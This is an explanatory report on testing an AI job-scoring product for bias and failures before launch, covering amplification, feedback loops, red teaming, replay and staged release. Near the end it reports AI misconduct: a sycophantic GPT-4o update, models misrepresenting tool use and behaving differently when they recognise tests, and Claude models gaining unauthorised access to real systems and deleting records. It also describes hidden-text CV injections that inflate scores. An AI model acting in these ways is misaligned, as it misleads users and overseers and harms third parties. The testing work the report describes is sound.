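Hazard H3 in the developer's table is that scores strengthen an existing prejudice about who suits a job. Tests for it need to measure change, because a single comparison of groups can't show whether the product has widened a gap or will widen it further. Suppose the job-scoring product advances 10% of men and 9% of women in its pre-release test, an impact ratio of 0.90 that looks acceptable on its own. If the employer's recruiters used to select men and women at a ratio of 0.97, the product has made the disparity worse. If next year's version learns from this year's selections, the ratio may fall again.

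A model may strengthen a prejudice by exaggerating patterns in its training data. The prejudice can also grow if the product's decisions are used to train the next version, or if recruiters adopt the product's biases.

### When a model exaggerates its data

*Bias amplification* means that a product's output shows a stronger link between group and outcome than its training data did. The measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that label photographs with an activity and the sex of the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated a group's share:

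b = cases with this outcome and this group / cases with this outcome in all groups

Amplification = b in the output − b in the training data

Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the model's labels for new ones, so the model amplified the imbalance by 18 percentage points. The average amplification was 5.0 points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points in a second task that involved objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the imbalance grew by an average of 7.2 points in those where one sex already made up more than 70% of the people.

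Maximizing a model's accuracy can be enough to make it exaggerate a pattern. Suppose 66% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and nothing in the photographs indicates the cook's sex. A model that always answers "woman" will be right 66% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 66% of the photographs would preserve the original proportion, but would be right only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²).

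Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this explanation with a model that judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but they skewed the training labels so that 53% were "sad". The model reproduced this 3-point skew when the labels were otherwise accurate, but called every set sad when they were otherwise random. Hiring records are noisy too, since recruiters often disagree, so a model trained on them could turn a slight preference into a firm rule.

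To test for amplification, the job-scoring developer can run the product on past applications and compare its choices with the recruiters'. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied for warehouse jobs, and the product advances as many people as the recruiters interviewed:

| | Men | Women | Men's share | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters interviewed | 120 | 100 | 54.5% | 0.83 |
| Product advances | 140 | 80 | 63.6% | 0.57 |

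The amplification is 9.1 points. Both rows must cover the same applicants, because a change in who applies would also change the men's share. Zero amplification isn't enough to pass, because the recruiters' own choices may be prejudiced.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the labels across the whole batch to keep each sex's share close to its share in the training data. This reduced amplification by 40.5% in one task and 47.5% in the other, with almost no loss of accuracy. A hiring product that adjusted its selections by sex in this way would risk breaking the US ban on separate cut-offs.

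### Amplification in image and text generators

Text-to-image models can also amplify bias. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training set.

Bias doesn't always shrink steadily from one version of a model to the next. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) generated 100 images per occupation with each of four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and compared them with US employment figures. On average, the versions under-represented women by between 20 percentage points (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) and 31 (SDXL). Women make up 48% of US scientists but appeared in only 1–18% of the images of scientists. The images exaggerate an imbalance in the workforce, but it's unclear how much of that the models added, because the training images may already have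 contained too few women.

The same problem is harder to solve for text generators, whose suppliers rarely publish their training data. *BiasLab* (2026) found that language models consistently lean towards one side on workplace questions such as remote work and employment gaps, but it didn't compare this bias with the training data. The job-scoring developer can't make that comparison either, so it tests whether the product strengthens the bias in an employer's past decisions.

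### When decisions become data

The best-known research on feedback through data concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 simulation of PredPol, a commercial program. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's crime records and used public health data to estimate where drug use actually occurred. The simulated police found more crime where the program sent them, so it kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated crime rates. Those neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

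Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a simple model. An urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. The police never learn that the rates are equal. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although a share proportional to its crime rate would be 11/21, or about 52%.

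This result depends on several assumptions:

- A crime enters the records only if an officer is there to find it.
- Officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.
- The software keeps a count of crimes and no other information.
- The crime rates never change, even when patrols do.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. In a simulation of two Oakland neighbourhoods, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but received 100%. When Ensign and colleagues let residents' reports count for half of the data, their formula put the long-run share at about 60%, which is still too high but far below 100%. That version assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which is doubtful. In the researchers' simulations of PredPol, the problem persisted even with many reports. These results come from simulations, so they show how such a loop can arise but don't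 measure what happened to real patrols.

The researchers also found that the police can correct this by discarding some records of the crimes they find before updating the software. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the police discard 90% of the records from there and 10% of those from the other. This offsets the extra attention, and in simulations the patrols moved towards the correct shares.

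Hiring fits the first assumption fairly well, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Hiring also has no equivalent of residents' reports unless someone reads the rejected applications.

### How an impact ratio can compound

The job-scoring developer doesn't train the language model, but it can still create a loop. It might add the CVs of recently hired people to the prompt as examples, or adjust the prompt to match recruiters' latest choices. Those recruiters chose from a list the product gave them. For simplicity, "retraining" here includes such changes. (A chatbot that learns to flatter people from their ratings has a similar loop, which the next section covers.)

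Suppose groups A and B are equally qualified, and the product always advances 10% of group A. The first version advances 8% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.80. The second version treats those selections as the right answers and therefore starts from a ratio of 0.80. It then marks group B down by another 20%:

New ratio = 0.80 × ratio in the training data

The ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and then to 0.51. Out of 100,000 applicants from group B, 8,000 advance under the first version, 6,400 under the second and 5,120 under the third, when 10,000 should have advanced each time.

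The ratio declines because the example assumes a new 20% penalty in every round. Such a penalty could come from bias amplification, or from a fault, such as lost columns, that keeps affecting the same group. If the product only reproduced its data, the ratio would stay at 0.80, which would still be unfair.

Independent judgements can limit the decline. Suppose recruiters judge a random sample of all applications without seeing the scores, treat both groups equally, and provide half of each round's training examples. The table compares the possibilities:

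| Training examples | New penalty each round | First version | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product's own decisions | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Product's own decisions | None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half independent | 20% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Half independent | None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Independent examples are enough to stop the ratio from falling to zero, but the ratio recovers only if the developer also removes the cause of the new penalty.

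### Simulating several rounds before release

The developer can find out which row its product resembles by replaying past applications as if they had arrived over several years:

1. Divide the applications into five batches with a similar mix of jobs and applicants.
2. Have an independent panel judge a random sample from each batch.
3. Run the product on the first batch and record whom it advances.
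4. Update the product from those decisions, in the way planned for after launch.
5. Repeat with the next batch, calculating the impact ratio and the false negative rates against the panel's judgements each time.

The developer should also run a copy that it never updates, since a fall in both copies would point to a difference between the batches. The developer should repeat the simulation with the batches in different orders, because chance alone can separate identical groups in the urn model.

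With 20,000 applicants from each group in every batch and about 10% advancing, the impact ratio has a margin of error of roughly 0.05. The simulation would easily detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.64, but could miss a loss of 1% per round. Because it replays old applications, it also can't show changes in who applies, such as women no longer applying to an employer after hearing that it rarely interviews them.

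### When people learn the product's bias

Glickman and Sharot studied feedback through people in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

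Another 50 people then did the task with this model. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change theirs. The main measure was their first answer, given before they saw the model's. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 49.9% before they worked with the model to 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and 61.4% in the last block. The effect was large, at 0.84 standard deviations. The participants' own judgement had shifted, so they were no longer just accepting bad advice.

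When participants saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow significantly. This was partly because those answers were less biased than the model's. The label also had an effect, since participants who thought the model was a person reached only 55.3% in the last block.

A test with Stable Diffusion examined something closer to social prejudice. Participants picked which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

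The researchers don't know how long these effects last. In another of their experiments, accurate advice made people's own judgements more accurate, so people can also learn good habits from a product.

### Screening applicants with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested the effect on hiring decisions. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the US, recruited online. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

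Participants worked first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed them. The table shows the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Chance of choosing more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
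| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% |
| Severely favour non-White candidates | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the recommendations. They resisted severe bias only slightly.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI's advice. The four main candidates were equally good, so agreeing with the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and participants had to favour one group because they couldn't choose two from each. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 tasks, probably because some were not reading closely, and the researchers excluded those tasks. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and the AI gave yes-or-no recommendations rather than scores.

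In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (2025), Getahun, Shank and colleagues report preliminary experimental findings that a high AI score helped male candidates more than female ones. A product could therefore score men and women equally and still contribute to unequal decisions.

### Whether warnings and training help

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening the candidates. This test, common in workplace bias training, measures how quickly people link a group with an idea such as high status. Taking it first shifted choices away from stereotypes by about 13%. The interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the follow-up comparisons was, so the result is weak support for such training.

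Distrusting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its bias either. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against one. The larger shift matters because many recent language models favour women or Black candidates in paired tests, and recruiters may not look for bias in that direction.

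In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested a direct warning on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each pair, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The researchers told one group that its AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that its AI was fair.

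The two groups followed the advice equally often. Without AI, participants had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. The warning didn't prevent discrimination. It may have reduced it, but this can't be determined because no group used the discriminatory AI without a warning.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

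The professionals in that study followed the AI far less than the University of Washington participants did. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other reasons to prefer one over another. The 90% figure therefore shows how far people can follow biased advice in favourable conditions, and shouldn't be used to predict what recruiters will do.

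Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Aylin Caliskan, a co-author of the Washington study, says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. Kaya and Bogers (2026) had such data for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* because Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the company's recruiters searched a CV database and contacted suitable people, and they could first look at a list recommended by AI.

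Women were 70% as likely as men to be among the AI's top recommendations. They were 81% as likely to be selected when recruiters ignored the AI and 85% as likely when recruiters used it. So recruiters corrected much of the AI's bias, and they selected women and men slightly more equally with the AI than without it.

That is encouraging, but recruiters chose when to consult the AI, and may have done so for jobs where the ratio would have been higher anyway. Jobindex also hid names, photographs and gender, which made it harder to favour a group deliberately. It did not retrain the model during the study, so the study did not test feedback through data.

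The Danish recruiters made part of the correction through their own searches, which produced a ratio of 0.88 after they had looked at the AI's list. Recruiters using the job-scoring product can't do the same, because it hides everyone below the cut-off, including the people it has wrongly rejected.

### Testing recruiters with and without the product

The developer should therefore run its own experiment, with working recruiters and invented applicants so that nobody loses a real interview. It can assign recruiters at random to three groups, who read the same applications:

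- without scores
- with the product's real scores
- with scores that the developer has secretly tilted for or against one group

Comparing the first two groups shows whether the product changes whom recruiters choose. The third group shows whether recruiters would notice and correct a bias that the developer's other tests had missed. Some sets of applicants should contain equally good candidates and others a clear best one, because advice has more influence when there is little else to base a choice on. To check whether recruiters are learning the bias, the developer can have them judge some applications without scores at the start and again at the end. Repeating this a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

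Suppose each group has 40 recruiters, and each recruiter makes 50 choices between an equally qualified man and woman. That is 2,000 choices per group, but one person's choices tend to be similar. If the correlation between the same recruiter's choices is 0.05, the earlier formula for near-duplicate tests gives 2,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 580 independent choices. The difference between two groups then has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The test would detect a shift like the 26 points that moderate bias caused in the Washington study, but not a shift of 2 or 3 points.

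If the developer plans to rely on a warning or a training course, it should test it on a random half of the recruiters who see tilted scores. If that half doesn't resist the tilt measurably better than the other half, the developer shouldn't count the warning or course as a safeguard and has to reduce the bias in the scores instead.

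## Testing the whole product with experts and users before launch

So far the job-scoring developer has mostly tested its product in parts, for example by testing the model on clean text and recruiters on applications chosen for an experiment. It also needs to test the whole product, with real files going through the extraction software and the model to produce a ranked list for a recruiter with a vacancy to fill. It can work up to this in five stages, and the product affects real applications only in the last one.

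| Stage | What it reveals | What it misses | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Failures that a determined person can cause | How often they happen in ordinary use | Testers who read disturbing output, and outsiders if the test is badly isolated |
| Trial with typical users | Confusion and over-reliance | Rare failures and slow changes in habits | Hardly anyone, if the applicants are invented |
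| Replay of past inputs | How often the product fails on real files | People's reactions, and new kinds of input | People in the old records, if their data leak |
| Silent running beside the existing process | Problems with current inputs, and disagreements with recruiters | How recruiters behave once they see the scores | Current applicants, if their data leak |
| Release to a small share of users | Real decisions and their results | Failures too rare to appear in a small share | Real applicants |

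No stage replaces the others. For example, a red team can show that hidden text in a CV raises its score, but not how many applicants hide text. A replay can count those applicants, but only if the testers think to check for hidden text.

### Planning a red team exercise

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). But red teaming covers very different exercises, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no agreement on what testers should attack, who they should be or what a company should do with the results. It concluded that using red teaming to answer every worry about safety "verges on security theater". A developer's claim to have red-teamed its product therefore means little unless the developer gives those details.

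The developer takes the scope of testing from the hazard list and writes a goal for each hazard it wants to test. A tester must be able to clearly reach or fail to reach each goal. For hidden text (H9), the goal might be to get a CV with no relevant experience into the top ten. For changed job descriptions (H5), it might be to make the product score two applicants for the same job against different descriptions. Some goals should involve good applicants losing out. In the ARIA pilot, NIST told red teamers that an application also failed if it withheld information it should have given. Testers also need some time without a goal, because a team that attacks only the listed hazards will rarely find a new one.

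It can be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. In 111 of 741 judgements (15%), ARIA's trained annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules. The developer should write down what counts as a successful attack before testing starts.

NIST's questionnaire for red teamers is a good starting point for the records. It covers how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort the attacks took, how obvious the failures were and whether anything harmful happened outside the scenario. The job-scoring developer should also keep the exact file, the job description, the model version and the full output, or nobody will be able to repeat the attack. The developer should record failed attempts too, since three successes in five attempts suggest a much weaker product than three in 500.

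Each finding then has to become a test that the developer can repeat. Suppose a tester adds a sentence in white text to a weak CV, and its score rises from 31 to 88. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Upload the same file ten times, because scores vary between runs, and count how often the trick works.
2. Remove everything from the file that the trick doesn't need. This shows whether the fault lies in the model or in extraction software that passes on invisible text.
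3. Write 40 variants with other wording, languages and hiding places, and keep 20 of them from the people working on the fix.
4. Set a pass mark, for instance that hidden text may raise the average score by no more than 5 points.
5. Fix the fault, run all 40 variants, and run them again whenever the prompt, the model or the extraction software changes.

The same test should include honest CVs. A filter that deletes very small text would stop some tricks, but it would also delete a qualification that an applicant put in a footnote.

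### Choosing the testers

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* for using members of the public as testers, because a company's own testers may know too much about the product, favour the company's categories of harm over those its users would choose, and have backgrounds that are too similar. They describe an exercise linked to ARIA that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people, and another, led from Singapore, that covered nine countries and languages.

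The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kennedy and colleagues give few results and don't compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team working on the same product, so the exercises don't show how much more the public found.

Some attacks depend on what the tester knows. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, the testing firm AIDX tested a customer service chatbot for Malaysian clients with attacks based on Malaysian religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. A tester who didn't know the country would have struggled to write them. Another firm, Advai, improved its attacks on a fact-checking service after learning how each step of the software passed its work to the next. It therefore makes sense to show some red teamers how the product works and have others test it without that knowledge.

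A varied team can be small. The research organisation NORC had five of its staff test a health assistant for people who care for older adults before any study participants used it, according to its *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026). The five included public health researchers and non-technical staff. For the job-scoring product, a team of six might consist of a recruiter, a security specialist, a professional CV writer, a warehouse worker in his late fifties, someone who applies for jobs with a screen reader, and someone with foreign qualifications.

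### What users and experts noticed in the ARIA pilot

ARIA gives better evidence that a tester's background matters, because it recorded both users' opinions and experts' judgements. The example results that NIST published cover three applications and draw on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. After each session the testers answered a questionnaire, and trained annotators assessed the conversations. The table shows both sets of ratings for the field tests, where 10 is the riskiest:

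| Application | Field testers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| Meal planner | 2.03 | 3.56 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 5.00 | 3.58 |

The testers were happier than the annotators with the two planners and less happy with the TV guide, which they found unhelpful and incomplete. But the typical tester strongly disagreed that the guide had revealed spoilers (a risk of 0), while the annotators put its rule-breaking at 3.26. This may be because people who haven't watched a programme can't always recognise a spoiler. The comparison is loose, because the annotators also counted withheld information as rule-breaking, the two groups answered different questions, and 19 people is a small sample.

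A recruiter is in a similar position when the job-scoring product drops half a CV. She would notice a clumsy summary, but nothing on the screen shows that ten years of work history are missing. Someone has to compare the original file with what the model received.

The TV guide also scored worse in the field (4.29) than under red teaming (3.55) or on fixed prompts (2.29), so red teamers don't always find the most problems. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Branching Out* that users may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the model may cope badly with automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. Problems that users missed can explain only a small part of the gap, because the annotators rated the field conversations at 3.56 and the fixed prompts at 6.30. The fixed prompts were unusual, including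 one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

NIST's scenarios used harmless stand-ins for serious risks. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and dietary requirements represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. This let members of the public attack the applications safely, but a model that withholds spoilers may still reveal medical records.

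In a follow-up exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST had not published the results when the article appeared, so other developers couldn't turn them into tests of their own.

### Trials with recruiters and applicants

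A user trial should give people a goal and let them decide how to reach it. ARIA's field testers first talked to an application about any topic they liked. They then planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a series, until they felt they had what they needed. Afterward, they reported in a questionnaire whether they trusted the application and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. NIST says such tests can reveal which functions people encounter in practice, and whom the product helps or harms.

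The job-scoring developer can give recruiters a vacancy, 200 invented applications and an afternoon to produce a shortlist. It should record what they do as well as what they say. A recruiter may honestly believe that she read every application above the cut-off, when the log shows that she opened nine of 40. (The experiment with deliberately tilted scores, described earlier, can use the same set-up.)

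Applicants should take part too. The developer can ask a dozen people to upload their own CVs, including scans and phone photographs, then show them the extracted text and ask what is missing. They will notice at once if the system has left out a job.

Small trials are good at finding common problems but often miss rare ones. If a confusing screen misleads one recruiter in five, a trial with ten recruiters has an 89% chance of including at least one whom it misleads. If it misleads one in a hundred, the chance is under 10%. Trials also tend to make the product look better than it is, because people who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual. Recruiters may stop reading CVs only after months of using the product, which an afternoon's trial won't show.

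### Singapore's test of working applications

The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, arranged for outside specialists to test complete applications. It began the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, bringing together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that summarised medical reports and a tool that screened job candidates. For the screening tool, the testers chose to measure impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined.

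Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Public benchmarks were little help with questions specific to one organisation, such as whether a chatbot had answered correctly from a company's own documents. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most firms ran only a few hundred test cases, although two ran tens of thousands or more. By the calculation given earlier, 300 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

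Specialists can miscalculate how many prompts are needed to catch a rare failure. In an article within the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. But 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

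The job-scoring developer can learn most from Changi General Hospital, which tested an application that extracted facts from patients' reports and recommended when to see them again. The hospital first compared the application's recommendations with a doctor's. Its testing partner, Softserve, also compared the extracted facts with a correct list, and used ordinary code to run those facts through the medical guideline's decision rules. When a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could then tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The developer would likewise spot the lost columns immediately by inspecting the text between extraction and scoring.

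Testers also looked for excessive caution. For the airport chatbot, they measured the share of refused requests that it should have answered.

The pilot is better evidence of how companies test than of what the tests find, because the foundation chose not to see the results, so nobody can count the failures. Sixteen of the 17 applications were also already in use, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group, so most of the testing was not done before launch. IMDA has since used the experience in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

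### Replaying past inputs

A developer that already has customers, or can borrow an employer's archive, can run old inputs through a new version. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has done this on a large scale. The company takes real conversations from users who let it use their data, removes identifying details, and deletes the old model's last answer. The new model writes a replacement, and another model checks it for misconduct, such as lying about its use of a tool. OpenAI uses the rate of misconduct in these replacements to forecast the rate after release.

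The company tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. Half of the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or about 7.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report more mixed results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For types of misconduct whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in seven. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misconduct before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

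On average, those forecasts scored no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The replay came closer for 11 of the 20 types, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed most. A developer most needs to know about the types that change most, but can't tell in advance which they will be.

The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser and presents this as a search. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't reproduce the software around the model closely enough. With a perfect copy of that software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

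Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had another model imitate the agents' tools. At first, a program that compared imitation runs with real ones picked the imitation as the real run only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model received the original records and files, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

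The job-scoring developer must start its replay from the original uploads. The old extraction software has already dropped the columns from the stored text, so if the replay starts there, the new version will appear to work perfectly. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, so their accuracy figures don't cover a product whose main input is a file.

OpenAI says it can't expect replay to measure misconduct that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old records also don't show how people will respond to a new product. A developer with no records of its own can still learn something from public ones. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for its own recent data.

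### Running silently beside the existing process

In silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the product scores new applications as they arrive, while recruiters work as before and never see the scores. This tests the product on current files, job descriptions and workload.

For the job-scoring product, it may also be the last chance to learn what happens to rejected applicants, because recruiters are still reading every application. Suppose the recruiters interview 300 people over four weeks, and the product would have hidden 24 of them. The developer can read all 24 applications and find out why. It should also read some applications that the product ranked highly and the recruiters rejected, since the recruiters may have been wrong.

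The recruiters must not see the scores, or the product will influence their decisions. The method's main weakness is that it therefore can't show whether recruiters will rely on the scores too much. Silent running does not affect who gets the job, but the developer still needs a lawful basis for processing the applicants' data.

### Releasing to a small share of users

A staged release limits how many people a failure can hurt. The job-scoring developer could begin with 1% of its expected volume and move to 10% if all goes well. It should randomly assign whole vacancies, rather than individual applicants, to the new product so that people competing for the same job go through the same process.

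At 1% of volume, the product handles about 190 applications a week. If it fails on 1 application in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in the first week is 17%. At 10% of volume, the chance is 85%. A first week without failures at 1% is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and the developer should set the length of each stage by the number of applications rather than a fixed number of weeks.

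Someone also has to be able to notice a failure, and few rejected applicants will know enough to complain. So during the staged release, recruiters should read a random sample of the applications below the cut-off as well as those above it.

A developer can restore the previous version within hours, but some harm can't be undone. An applicant who was wrongly rejected can't be interviewed for a job that someone else has taken. In the early stages, the employer could hold all rejections for a week to allow time to correct mistakes. The developer also has to agree in advance which results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

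### How a flattering model passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* ("sycophancy" is the field's word for flattery and excessive agreement). OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

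The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. Another rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, which is a different problem. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with other users'. The small group that tried the update seemed to like it.

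Before every launch, OpenAI has expert testers talk to the model to catch what automated tests miss. Before one launch, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the favourable metrics, and it decided to launch the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

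OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for flattery before launch, even though it had discussed the risk for some time. Its published rules for the model also discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems.

The A/B test could not fill the gap because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI had trained the model to win thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings to see whether users liked it. People often enjoy agreement, so a more flattering model would tend to do well. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A user may like a flattering answer at first and later regret acting on it.

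OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease. It now says that was the wrong call, but the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. "Slightly off" is vague, and the company doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If every such remark stopped a launch, few products would be released.

A better response is to delay the launch long enough to measure what makes the testers uneasy. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new models 200 business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the new model favored the user's own plans by a wider margin than the old model did, the company would have had a measurement supporting the testers' impression to weigh against the A/B test.

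OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let poor behaviour block a launch even when the evidence is a matter of judgement, and in some cases to let volunteers try a version before launch. It also said it would treat no launch as small. The job-scoring developer could make a similar mistake if it judged its product by recruiters' satisfaction, because recruiters may like a ranking best when it confirms their own preferences.

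### When the model recognises the test

Testers assume that a product will behave the same way after launch. That is less certain if the model can tell it is being tested, which OpenAI reports models are increasingly able to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that its tests before release indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

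A model may behave better when it classifies a conversation as a test than it would in ordinary use, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Realistic test material, such as replayed conversations, helps. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from conventional test sets.

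The job-scoring developer can run the same check by mixing its invented CVs with real ones and asking the model which are tests. If the model picks out the invented ones, perhaps because they all have tidy dates and employers called "ABC Ltd", the developer should make them more realistic. The developer can also compare the scores from invented CVs with those from a replay. The problem is probably smaller here, because a model that only returns a number has fewer ways to misbehave than an agent, but the check takes only an hour.

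### When the test itself causes harm

A model that mistakes the real world for a test can be dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They had considerable evidence that the systems were real, but tended to disregard or misread it. Some of the organisations suffered damage, including deleted records.

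Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the models could behave so badly. None of them included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, as intended.

AISI had a similar incident, in which agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

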